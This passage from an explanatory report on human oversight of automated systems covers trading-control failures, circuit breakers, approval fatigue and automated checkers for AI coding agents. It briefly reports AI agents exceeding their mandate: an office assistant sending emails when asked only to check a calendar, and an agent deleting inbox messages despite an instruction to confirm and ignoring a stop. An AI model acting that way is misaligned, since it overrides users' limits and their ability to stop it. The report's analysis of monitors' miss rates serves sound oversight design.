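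A single well-documented case can show such connections, which a firm could easily miss if it examined each control separately, but it is poor evidence of how often monitoring fails. If the covering desk had phoned the trader at 08:57, the loss would probably have been smaller, and the regulators might never have published an account of the morning. Faults that monitors catch early leave few public records, so enforcement cases make monitoring look less reliable than it is.

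### The missing limit

Both regulators gave the most weight to London's lack of a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, and by 2022 it was set at US$4 billion. The same block in London would have cancelled the whole order. A hard block on orders above 95% of a company's average daily trading volume would also have cancelled it, but the London system applied that block to orders sent directly to exchanges and not to orders sent through the algorithms.

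Another control was too loose. It suspended trading in a share once the price had moved 15% from its level when the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% in March 2020 because of the market turmoil at the start of the COVID pandemic, and nobody reviewed it again until after the 2022 error. On 2 May, the control suspended only eight orders, worth US$2.4 billion.

The bank tested controls one system at a time. It did not follow a test order from entry to the exchange to see what would happen if a trader wrongly overrode a soft block. Such a test might have shown how much depended on the trader's response to that block.

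There had been plenty of warnings about Citigroup's trading controls since 2018. The Prudential Regulation Authority lists many, including these:

- **May 2018:** the Electronic Execution desk resent part of the buying half of a paired trade but saw the alert about the selling half too late. Its monitoring tool did not rank alerts by size. The bank lost US$2.7 million.
- **August 2020:** internal auditors found that nobody was checking whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks, including in the order-entry system that later produced the 2022 error. They warned that erroneous orders might disrupt the market.
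- **November 2020:** auditors tested 31 controls in the business that included the trader's desk and judged 61% of them effective.
- **May 2021:** a software fault made the bank generate about 600 orders a second for one share, more than a million in all. The exchange noticed first. Citigroup's monitors received no alert because the fault had also disabled the control that would have produced one.
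- **November 2021:** the regulator, which had criticised the bank's controls in 2019 and 2020, told it that they still fell short and ordered an outside review of the technology behind its high-frequency trading.

Citigroup acted on these warnings, and by the end of May 2022 it had fixed a significant majority of the problems its own reviewers had found. None of the warnings the regulator describes mentioned the missing basket limit, although the regulator had stressed hard and soft blocks on large trades in an August 2020 letter to firms. The audits could also give false reassurance. In November 2020, auditors judged the monitoring of certain control alerts in electronic execution to be effective, but eighteen months later the Electronic Execution desk failed to escalate the 284 alerts.

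### Repairs and fines

By 13 May 2022 Citigroup had introduced a US$4 billion hard block on baskets in London and extended the 95% volume limit to orders sent through its algorithms. It had also cut the limit on a single order from US$2 billion to US$250 million and returned the price threshold to 5%. These limits would stop a repeat of the error, but a smaller one could still get through. If a trader entered US$580 million instead of US$58 million, the basket would fall below the US$4 billion hard block and trigger the US$100 million soft block, so the outcome could again depend on the trader reading the warning.

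In May 2024 the FCA fined the bank £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million over its controls, both after a 30% discount for settling. Germany's regulator, BaFin, fined Citigroup's German arm €12,975,000, also over its controls (BaFin, *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The German arm had outsourced its monitoring to London but remained responsible for it (Markets Media, *German regulator fines Citi for fat finger trades*, 2024). It said the matter arose from "an individual error" (Zawya, *Citigroup fined $14mln in Germany for regulatory lapses*).

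The crash also led ESMA (2024) and national regulators to review pre-trade controls at investment firms across the EU, including how firms set limits and use hard and soft blocks. The review, which ended in July 2025, found that most firms had such controls, but that their implementation and governance often differed and were "not always robust" (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II*, 2025).

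## Working out whether a person can act in time

The Citigroup error ran for almost 14 minutes, and the trader did not notice it for more than ten. A firm can estimate such times in advance, and should do so before it decides how much to rely on a person watching the screen.

### The response-time calculation

The response time, *T*, runs from the start of a fault to the moment the system stops. It has five parts:

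*T* = alert + notice + diagnose + obtain authority + stop

The table gives invented times for a trading desk, except that the five seconds for the alert is the maximum under RTS 6.

| Step | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The software detects the fault and displays an alert | 5 |
| Notice | Someone on the desk sees the alert | 60 |
| Diagnose | They work out whether it is a real fault | 300 |
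| Obtain authority | They find a manager who can approve a stop | 120 |
| Stop | They use the kill switch and the exchange cancels the orders | 10 |
| **Total** | | **495** |

If *r* is the rate of harm, the loss before the stop is *r* × *T*. At $200,000 a minute, 495 seconds (8.25 minutes) cost the firm $1.65 million.

The firm can also run the calculation backwards. To lose no more than $500,000 on a single fault, it must keep losses to $500,000 ÷ 8.25 minutes, or about $60,600 a minute. Automatic limits have to enforce this rate, because it must hold while the people on the desk are still reacting. By slowing the losses, these limits give people time to use their judgement.

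To set those limits, the firm has to convert harm into a dollar volume of orders. If a faulty trade loses 1% of its value, the desk could trade about $6 million a minute. The desk in the earlier example, with 200 sales running at once and 18 orders of $5,000 sent every second, would trade $5.4 million a minute, just under that limit. Citigroup sold its faulty basket at about $100 million a minute.

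The alternative is to shorten the response time. If the person watching can stop trading without asking a manager, the desk saves 120 seconds, but at $200,000 a minute it still loses $1.25 million. If that person also pauses the algorithm before diagnosing the fault, the response time falls to 75 seconds and the loss to $250,000. The desk will then sometimes pause an algorithm that was working properly, so this approach suits systems where an unnecessary pause does little harm.

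A limit on the total loss does not depend on anyone's reaction time. Software could shut an algorithm down once it had lost $500,000, much as RTS 6 requires a shutdown after a preset number of repetitions. But the limit could fail if the software miscalculated the loss, for example because a price feed was missing, as Citigroup's was.

The formula assumes a steady rate of harm. If the rate starts at $200,000 a minute and doubles every two minutes, the loss after 495 seconds is about $9.5 million instead of $1.65 million. A desk that usually reacts within eight minutes may take 20 on a bad day, which would cost $4 million even at the steady rate. Designers should plan for both a slow response and a rising rate of harm, because a fault may well coincide with a busy market.

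### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, investigated jointly with the SEC. Their *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) gives the sequence of events.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company used an algorithm set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, using a combination of manual trading and algorithms that took price and time into account.

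High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade rapidly and hold positions briefly, probably bought many of the first contracts. They soon began to sell, which added to the trading volume, and the algorithm responded by selling faster. From 2:41 the E-mini fell about 3% in four minutes. It then fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds, as the waiting orders to buy shrank to less than 1% of their level that morning.

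With the example's response time of 495 seconds, someone who reacted at 2:32 would have stopped the algorithm just after 2:40, before the steepest fall. But there was little to react to at 2:32, unless someone had questioned the use of an algorithm that ignored price. Someone who reacted to the steep fall at 2:41 would have stopped it after 2:49, when the E-mini was already recovering.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, although the algorithm went on selling until about 2:51. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) puts the fall at 5.1% in 13 minutes and the rise at 6.4% in the next 23.

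Many individual shares fared worse after the E-mini had begun to recover. Firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell had built pauses into their systems so that traders and risk managers could assess the market before resuming. They now had to work out whether the price data were wrong and whether exchanges would later cancel some trades, leaving the firm with an unwanted position. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. According to the report's executive summary, a significant number of firms withdrew completely. Some other firms traded by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could keep up with only some of the shares.

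These pauses gave people time to think, but the rest of the market kept trading. With so few buyers and sellers left, some orders traded at placeholder prices as low as one cent or as high as $100,000. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, and the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel them. Most prices had returned to normal by about 3:00, after people had time to check their data and systems. Human judgement probably helped the market recover, but it took about a quarter of an hour. The pauses would probably have done less damage if everyone had stopped at once.

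### Price moves too short for a human reaction

Some price moves end before a person could notice them. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) argue that on such short timescales the market has become a system of machines alone.

The 2012 preprint *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* reports 18,520 cases, in US share prices recorded to the millisecond from 2006 to 2011, in which a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, in less than 1.5 seconds. For comparison, a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities a person needs about a second to notice a signal and physically react.

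The researchers then found that the sizes of moves lasting longer than a second followed a power law, in which each doubling of size makes an event rarer by the same factor. The pattern broke down as they included shorter moves, at around 650 milliseconds for falls and 950 milliseconds for rises. They took these durations as the points below which people stop influencing prices.

Their explanation is crowding. In their model, *N* traders choose among strategies based on recent price movements. Very fast algorithms have to be simple, so there are fewer possible strategies than traders, and many traders use the same one and buy or sell together. Price swings grow in proportion to *N* when the market is crowded, and roughly with the square root of *N* when it isn't. Four times as many traders would therefore make swings four times as large in a crowded market, but only about twice as large in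 an uncrowded one.

The model shows that crowding could produce such spikes, but it doesn't establish that crowding caused them. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that other explanations might fit, and that telling them apart might require data on who made each trade. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) blamed market rules and the division of trading among many exchanges. They pointed in particular to intermarket sweep orders, which let a trader take one exchange's available prices without that exchange first checking for better ones elsewhere.

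*Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found that a single order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of the events studied. A person could have sent such an order, so a spike doesn't have to come from machines reacting to one another.

Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, extended that work to 100 heavily traded US shares in each of two later years. The difference between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before a spike, and the largest jumps tended to follow only a small volume of trading. They suggest that traders cancel waiting orders, which leaves gaps between the remaining prices, and that the next order moves the price across a gap. They lacked full records of the waiting orders and do not rule out other causes, but their account rests on more direct evidence than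 the crowding model does.

The count rose from 526 events in 2014 to 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 events fell on 28 January, mostly in American Airlines shares, during a short squeeze (a rush to buy by traders who had bet on a fall). The two totals are therefore poor evidence of a steady increase.

For someone designing oversight, a spike's duration matters more than its cause, because nobody can step in before it ends, even if a person's order set it off. A firm can set a price limit on each order beforehand, so that its algorithm does not sell at whatever price remains. The studies covered only events shorter than 1.5 or two seconds, so they don't show that market trouble in general is too fast for people to act on, and the crash of 2010 took minutes.

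### Circuit breakers

Fast trading leaves people less time to act, and a circuit breaker can restore some of that time by pausing trading. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that, after the 2010 crash, the SEC approved a five-minute halt in any share that moved 10% within five minutes. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) says regulators later introduced price bands around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, and a share that crosses its band enters a "limit state". If the price does not move back within 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 normally halts the whole US stock market for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes it for the day. Outside US trading hours, a move of more than 3.5% in index futures within an hour triggers a two-minute pause (CME Group's *Frequently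 Asked Questions*).

Only the 15-minute halt is long enough for the 495-second response in the example. Two minutes cover about a quarter of it, and five seconds cover 1%. The five-second pause that ended the fall in the E-mini was therefore too short for most people to diagnose anything. CME Group (2010), which had an interest in defending its own safeguard, said the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders, but computers could have done much of that.

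Kirilenko and colleagues favour short pauses because a pause stops fast traders from racing ahead of everyone else and an auction at the reopening can bring buyers and sellers together, neither of which depends on human judgement. An advisory committee to the two regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but warned that it might be too short after major news (FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*).

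The evidence that circuit breakers calm markets comes largely from single episodes and interested parties. In December 2018, CME said that several ten-second pauses in share-index futures had prevented "even harder" falls (investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018)). Some orders sent by algorithms were rejected during those pauses, which could surprise a firm that had not planned for it. Optiver, a trading firm, says in *Market-wide circuit breakers* that exchanges coordinated the halts of March 2020 very well during normal hours, but argues that halts outside those hours make it harder to hedge (take a position that offsets a risk).

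Other episodes are less favourable to trading halts. In August 2015, exchanges paused trading in more than 1,200 US shares and funds, but *Revisiting Circuit Breakers in the Wake of Black Monday*, by Bourgaize Murray, cites a view that the halts appeared to do little to stop a steep fall. *Stock Swoon Tests Market Structure*, from Markets Media, reports that some market participants thought a halt in March 2020 was unnecessary. Germany's Xetra exchange switches to an auction instead, which slows trading without stopping it. These cases do not show what prices would have done under a different rule, because exchanges impose halts when prices are already moving sharply.

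A circuit breaker might speed up the fall it is meant to interrupt. As the price nears the threshold, traders who fear being locked in may rush to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) uses a theoretical model to show how it could arise. China introduced market-wide halts at falls of 5% and 7% in January 2016 and suspended them after four trading days, two of which had ended early. Its securities regulator partly blamed a magnet effect. Bad news can also drive prices to a threshold without a rush to sell, so the Chinese case does not settle how strong the effect is. It does suggest leaving more room between a first, short halt and the one that closes the market.

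### The Patriot: a minute to decide

In war, stopping the machine may be as dangerous as letting it act. The Patriot, a US air-defence system, fires missiles at incoming aircraft and missiles. Its crew can set it to require their approval for each engagement or to fire unless they veto. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen on their own side.

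The UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the first case, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and had received no response from the aircraft's identification equipment. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the US, so they contacted battalion headquarters by radio through another battery at the same site and did not have the widest possible picture of the airspace. Their training had focused on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms.

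A minute was too short for this crew to identify what they were looking at, though it is long compared with a spike in share prices. They could not pause and diagnose the problem later, because a real missile would have hit them. A wider picture of the airspace might have helped more than faster reactions.

*Patriot System Performance* (2005), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, found that the system's procedures were largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust the software. Coalition aircraft had made about 41,000 flights in 30 days, so even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to endanger some of them. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with new displays, software and training. Without those changes, a right of veto would have helped operators little.

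### Sorting actions by speed and reversibility

Liu and Xu suggest matching the human role to the risk. Software would handle low-risk tasks alone, people would supervise moderate-risk ones, and people would make the final decision in high-risk ones, including the use of autonomous weapons. That is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't account for high-risk actions that may be over before a person can decide anything.

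The table below therefore sorts actions by how quickly harm builds up compared with the response time, and by whether anyone can undo it. One process can contain actions from several cells. For example, a trader can approve the sale of 500,000 shares beforehand and watch it proceed over six hours, but only automatic limits can control the price of each small order.

Cancelling a trade only partly reverses it. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of 6 May 2010, but firms had stopped trading that afternoon partly because they feared such cancellations. Actions that are both fast and irreversible are the hardest case. If nobody can build automatic limits that are reliable enough for such an action, nobody should run the process, as Bainbridge advised.

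| | Easy to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **The action can wait for a person to examine it** | **Review after:** software drafts an internal report | **Approval before:** a firm puts a new algorithm into use, or a trader enters a very large order |
| **The action cannot wait, but harm builds up more slowly than a person can respond** | **Watching during:** a warehouse system sends parcels to the wrong bay and a backlog grows | **Watching during,** with automatic limits on the rate of harm: an algorithm sells shares over several hours |
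| **The harm is done before a person can respond** | **Review after:** a bank's software wrongly blocks a card payment | **Automatic limits alone:** an algorithm sends a small order at a price far from the market |

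## Asking a person to approve actions before they happen

Approval in advance suits actions that can wait and are hard to undo. A firm still has to decide which of those actions to send to a person, because every request takes time, and someone who has answered fifty harmless requests may not read the next one.

### Choosing what needs approval

Value is the easiest test to automate, because software can compare an order's notional value with a limit. It works badly for actions that involve little money but have large consequences, such as changing the limit itself. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a workspace where AI agents help scientists run computing jobs. The agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. In "approve" mode, they must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because doing so could change their permissions. They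 must also ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

When deciding which actions need a person's approval, whether an action can be undone is often a better test than its value. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI developer Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a second model checks risky actions instead of asking the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, edits inside the project folder skip that check because the user can review them later in a record of all changes to the code. Traders can exempt fewer actions this way because they usually cannot take back a sale.

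Novelty matters because nobody has a record of how a new kind of action turns out, such as a desk's first trade in a share or a customer's first payment to a recipient. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 64% said they read unexpected requests more carefully, and 77% said the same of requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

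A system can also refer a decision to a person when its confidence is low, but this misses the errors it makes confidently. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used a language model to sort 120 software tools by what they could do, such as spend money or delete files. Yan then simulated rules that banned one kind of action at a time. The model's sorting errors let through 14% of the tools that a rule should have stopped. Sending low-confidence cases to a person reduced that to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools that triggered an interruption or block from 4% to 7%.

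### Each action, the whole plan, or only what exceeds a limit

Suppose a trading desk handles 1,000 client orders a day, its algorithms split each into 2,000 smaller ones, and a person needs two minutes to check an order properly. Approving every small order would take about 67,000 hours of work a day. Approving every client order would take about 33 hours, or more than four people's full working days. If only 30 client orders exceed $5 million, approving just those would take one hour, but nobody would check a mistaken order for $4.9 million.

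Approving a plan or a strategy once also takes little time, and people seem to engage with plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some of those users probably just wanted the work done differently, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

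An agent may also depart from its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who approved an action, but the agent did not do what that person expected.

*Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026) calls one form of this problem authorization drift. In its example, a user asks an office assistant to only check the calendar for free meeting slots. The assistant reads the calendar, then searches related emails, drafts messages and sends them. It has standing permission to use all of these tools, so each step passes its own check, although the user never agreed to the whole sequence. The paper proposes software that compares each new step with the original task, which in this example blocks the email search.

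Approving a plan is safest when software prevents the system from deviating from it. For example, a trader who approves the sale of 500,000 shares needs a limit that stops the algorithm from selling more.

### ESMA's guidance on hard and soft blocks

ESMA's 2026 briefing divides this work between software and traders. Firms covered by RTS 6 must have hard blocks on an order's price, value and volume, on the number of messages they send, and on how often a strategy repeats. A firm may omit a block only if it is irrelevant or another control serves the same purpose, and must justify the omission in its yearly self-assessment. The blocks must cover every order sent to a trading venue, however small, and a firm cannot rely solely on the venue's checks.

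Traders must not be able to override a hard block, either alone or with someone else's consent. If a limit is wrong, the firm must review it thoroughly before changing it, and must involve risk management and compliance staff in any change. Traders also may not get around a hard block by splitting the order. ESMA wants firms to write the limits into the algorithm where possible. It also expects firms to have written procedures for when they still want to send an order that a control has stopped.

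Soft blocks are optional but "strongly recommended". They should use the same criteria with lower thresholds, and warn both the trader and the monitoring staff before the order goes out. ESMA recommends that overriding one should require active input, such as re-entering the order's details. Citigroup's pop-up, which let a trader dismiss hundreds of warnings at once, would fall well short of that. Repeated soft blocks should alert monitoring staff to look for unusual trading.

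Firms should base all these limits on quantitative data, including how easily each instrument trades and how much its price moves, and should document their reasons. They must test the controls before use, after any major change to them, and after any incident that suggests a fault. They should also count how often each control triggers. That count would show if a soft block triggers hundreds of times a day, but not whether anyone reads it, so a firm would also need to record how often traders override the block and how many of the orders they send through turn out to be wrong.

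### Why a limit on each slice is not enough

When an algorithm splits an order, the original is called the parent order and the pieces are called child orders, or slices. ESMA expects limits on the parent, limits on each slice, and a running total to keep the slices from adding up to more than the parent.

In the pension fund's sale from the first section, the parent order is worth $10 million and each of the 2,000 slices is worth $5,000. Suppose the broker blocks any slice above $100,000 and any parent order above $25 million.

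| Fault | Slice limit | Parent limit | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trader types an extra zero, and the $100 million order becomes 2,000 slices of $50,000 | Lets it pass | **Stops it** | Lets it pass |
| The order is correct, but the algorithm sends one slice of 50,000 shares, worth $1 million | **Stops it** | Lets it pass | Lets it pass |
| The order is correct, but the algorithm loses count and keeps selling | Lets it pass | Lets it pass | **Stops it** at slice 2,001 |

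In the first case, the broker would sell ten times too much without any slice coming near its limit. Lowering the slice limit to $40,000 would catch this mistake, but not one in which the algorithm sent 20,000 slices of $5,000.

None of the three limits would catch a trader who responds to the block by entering five separate $20 million orders, because each is a valid parent order with its own running total. To enforce ESMA's ban on getting around a block this way, a firm would need to track another total, such as one trader's sales of one share that day.

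### Where retail brokers put the customer

The US brokers that opened their accounts to AI agents in 2026 differed in what the customer approves. Public launched its agents on 31 March, Robinhood on 27 May, Coinbase on 11 June and SoFi in late June, according to Finder, a financial comparison site. Finder also compared the disclosures of these companies and Webull, another broker.

| Product | What the customer does beforehand | What limits or reveals the agent's trades |
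|---|---|---|
| **Robinhood** Agentic Trading | Puts money in a separate account | A notification of each trade, and a way to disconnect the agent |
| **Public** Agents | Approves each agent before it goes live | All activity stays within one brokerage environment |
| **SoFi** Composer | Sets trading rules, and can test them on past data | The rules themselves |
| **Coinbase** for Agents | Sets limits on capital, assets and trade size | A separate sub-account and the limits |
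| **Webull** MCP Server | Verifies order details | The customer's own monitoring; the disclosures describe no separate account |

Public and SoFi ask customers to approve a strategy, so customers have to predict how the agent or the rules will behave. SoFi still states in its disclosures that the customer makes the final decision on every trade. Coinbase's limits work even if the customer is asleep, and the company compares this to handing over a gift card instead of full access to an account. Robinhood does not supervise the agents, and its notifications put the customer on the loop at best. Robinhood's most useful safeguard may be the separate account, which limits the money the agent can trade with.

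All five companies' disclosures leave the risk of a bad trade with the customer. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which compensates customers for missing assets when a US broker fails, does not cover an agent's unwanted trade at a solvent broker. A separate Coinbase product, Coinbase Advisor, does require the user's approval before it takes any action.

### Lobstar Wilde: an instruction in place of a limit

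On 22 February 2026, an AI trading bot named Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small cryptocurrency tip to a stranger on the social network X but sent everything it held, worth about $250,000 by the bot's own account. Finder reports that an OpenAI employee had built the bot days earlier, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes".

That instruction was part of what the bot read, and nothing outside the bot enforced it. Yan describes a similar case, in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

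Finder points out that the bot was not a customer of any of the five platforms, and argues that their safeguards would not have helped because the mistake took only seconds. That is a good objection to notifications, but its speed would not have mattered if the software that released the money had refused any transfer above $500 without the builder's approval. Such a limit would also have caused few interruptions, since the bot's tips were supposed to be small.

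### How often people accept requests

Programming agents provide the most data on approval because they request it so often. Claude Code users accepted 93% of its requests according to an earlier Anthropic account, and 97% according to the company's August 2026 figures. These rates are consistent with approval fatigue, in which people who have seen many harmless requests start accepting new ones without reading them. They don't prove it, because most requests are probably harmless and an attentive user would also accept nearly all of them.

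In Salerno and colleagues' survey of users, 48% said they read approval requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate because people were reporting on themselves. One interviewee objected that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

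The best evidence comes from a test with a known right answer. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a programming study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

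The testers were working on projects that weren't theirs and had nothing at risk, so people protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, since it was about to replace most of these approval requests with its own checker. Even so, the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so ordinary users could catch several times as many and still miss half.

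Some people missed problems because the approval request contained too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A user who approves a routine-looking command to run a script, for example, also approves whatever the script contains. The sample consists of reported problems, so it cannot show how often review succeeds.

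As people gain experience with an agent, they seem to shift from approving its actions to watching it work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% among the most experienced. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, with the rate rising from about 5% to 9%. They may have learned when to step in, or the people who keep using the product may have been more comfortable with it from the start.

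### What happened when software took over the checking

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, in which an automated checker reviews actions instead of the user, the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans. The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. A quick filter flags doubtful actions, and a slower review then decides whether to block them. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

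Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff. The quick filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of them, and adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But the full system also missed more of the 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted: 17%, compared with 6.6% for the filter alone. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

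The checker blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six that the checker allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%, so these testers would have added almost nothing. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the checker and the testers each refused in this test.

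Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says auto mode's effect on cost and speed may be "small". The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

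In an independent comparison, Yan put 113 people from outside the software industry in charge of a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group was asked to approve every action. A second saw only the actions that a model had not already cleared. A third set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

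| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, in seconds | 142 | 120 | 129 |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The model in the second group identified all seven unwanted actions but passed them to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Anthropic's checker normally blocks an action itself, but in Yan's version the result depended on the person who answered, as with a soft block.

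The rules did poorly for a similar reason. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they saw. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan did not test that.

People may also have welcomed some of these actions. When the assistant wanted to call the airport to confirm a flight, 88% of the first group agreed, although nobody had asked for the call. The third group also included people Yan recruited after random assignment ended, so its result is less certain.

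### What the remedies achieve and cost

Reducing the number of requests saves time, but there is little evidence that people then read the remaining ones better. Yan's second group received eight fewer requests than the first and blocked slightly less. Eighteen requests in a day may be too few for fatigue to matter. But in Anthropic's test, people missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on, so eliminating fatigue would have solved only part of the problem.

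A firm that wants fewer approval requests must also decide which ones to drop. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends widening an agent's authority for one class of action at a time, using a record of past proposals and outcomes. It mentions a practitioner's suggestion to stop asking once people approve about 95% of requests unchanged, but notes that no measurement supports that figure. Claude Code's users accept 97%, so people could meet such a threshold just by approving requests without paying attention. The record should instead show how the actions turned out and include rejected and abandoned proposals.

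Forced input requires a person to do more than click, such as entering an order's details again. ESMA gives no measured effect for this, but it should catch simple slips, since few people type the same extra zero twice. It would not catch a mistaken belief, because a trader who thinks a field takes dollars when it takes index units will enter the same wrong number again. It would be better to ask for a different figure, such as the total value the trader expects, and have the software compare it with its own calculation. If each entry took 15 seconds, the 515 warnings in the first section's example would take more than two hours, but 30 large orders would take under eight minutes.

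A second approver helps only by catching faults that the first one misses. Two people who each caught 13.6% of faults independently would together catch about 25%, for twice the labour. The gain is smaller if the second person checks less closely because a colleague has already approved the order. ESMA does not regard the head of a trading desk as independent of that desk's traders for monitoring purposes, and the same concern applies to approval. A second approver is therefore easiest to justify for rare and very large decisions, where a firm can have someone from another team recalculate the figures from scratch.

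A compulsory delay gives people time to reconsider, or a colleague time to object. A five-minute delay makes little difference to an order that will take six hours to complete, but it adds risk for a trader who needs to sell $10 million of shares at once. If the share price typically moves 2% over a 390-minute trading day, it will typically move about 0.23% in five minutes (2% multiplied by the square root of 5/390). That is a gain or loss of about $23,000 on the order, with either equally likely. A firm could restrict the delay to unusual actions, such as a first payment to a new recipient. Lobstar Wilde's transfer would then have waited five minutes, but this would have saved the money only if its builder had been watching.

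## Designing alerts and staffing the people who watch them

People who monitor a trading algorithm can't read every order it sends. They see summary figures and get an alert when a figure crosses a threshold.

### What a monitoring screen shows

A typical trading monitor displays the five kinds of figures below. Each can reveal a fault, but harmless events can also change it and cause false alarms.

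| Figure | Fault it can reveal | Harmless event that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| **Position:** what the firm holds or owes | An algorithm keeps selling after its order is complete | A client makes a large sale |
| **Order rate** | A loop sends the same order again and again | The market is busy after news |
| **Rejections** by the exchange | The algorithm uses wrong prices | The exchange has halted the share |
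| **Profit and loss** | The algorithm trades at bad prices | The whole market falls |
| **Blocks triggered** | A trader has mistyped an order | An order is large but intended |

The figures on a monitoring display should come from different data sources where possible. Profit and loss depends on a price feed, for example, but the order rate does not, so a person watching both can still spot a runaway algorithm when the price feed fails. The loss of a feed should also trigger its own alert.

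RTS 6 requires an alert within five seconds, but a fast alert saves little time if the person monitoring has to search three other systems to understand it. An order-rate alert is easier to judge if it also shows the usual rate for that hour, the client's instruction and the name of the trader responsible.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a desk runs 1,000 algorithm sessions a day, each an hour long. In a normal session, profit follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $10,000, so about two-thirds of sessions end within $10,000 of zero. A certain fault adds a $30,000 loss. The desk can choose how large a loss triggers an alert.

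| Alert when the loss exceeds | Faulty sessions caught | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 98% | 159 |
| $20,000 | 84% | 23 |
| $30,000 | 50% | 1.4 |

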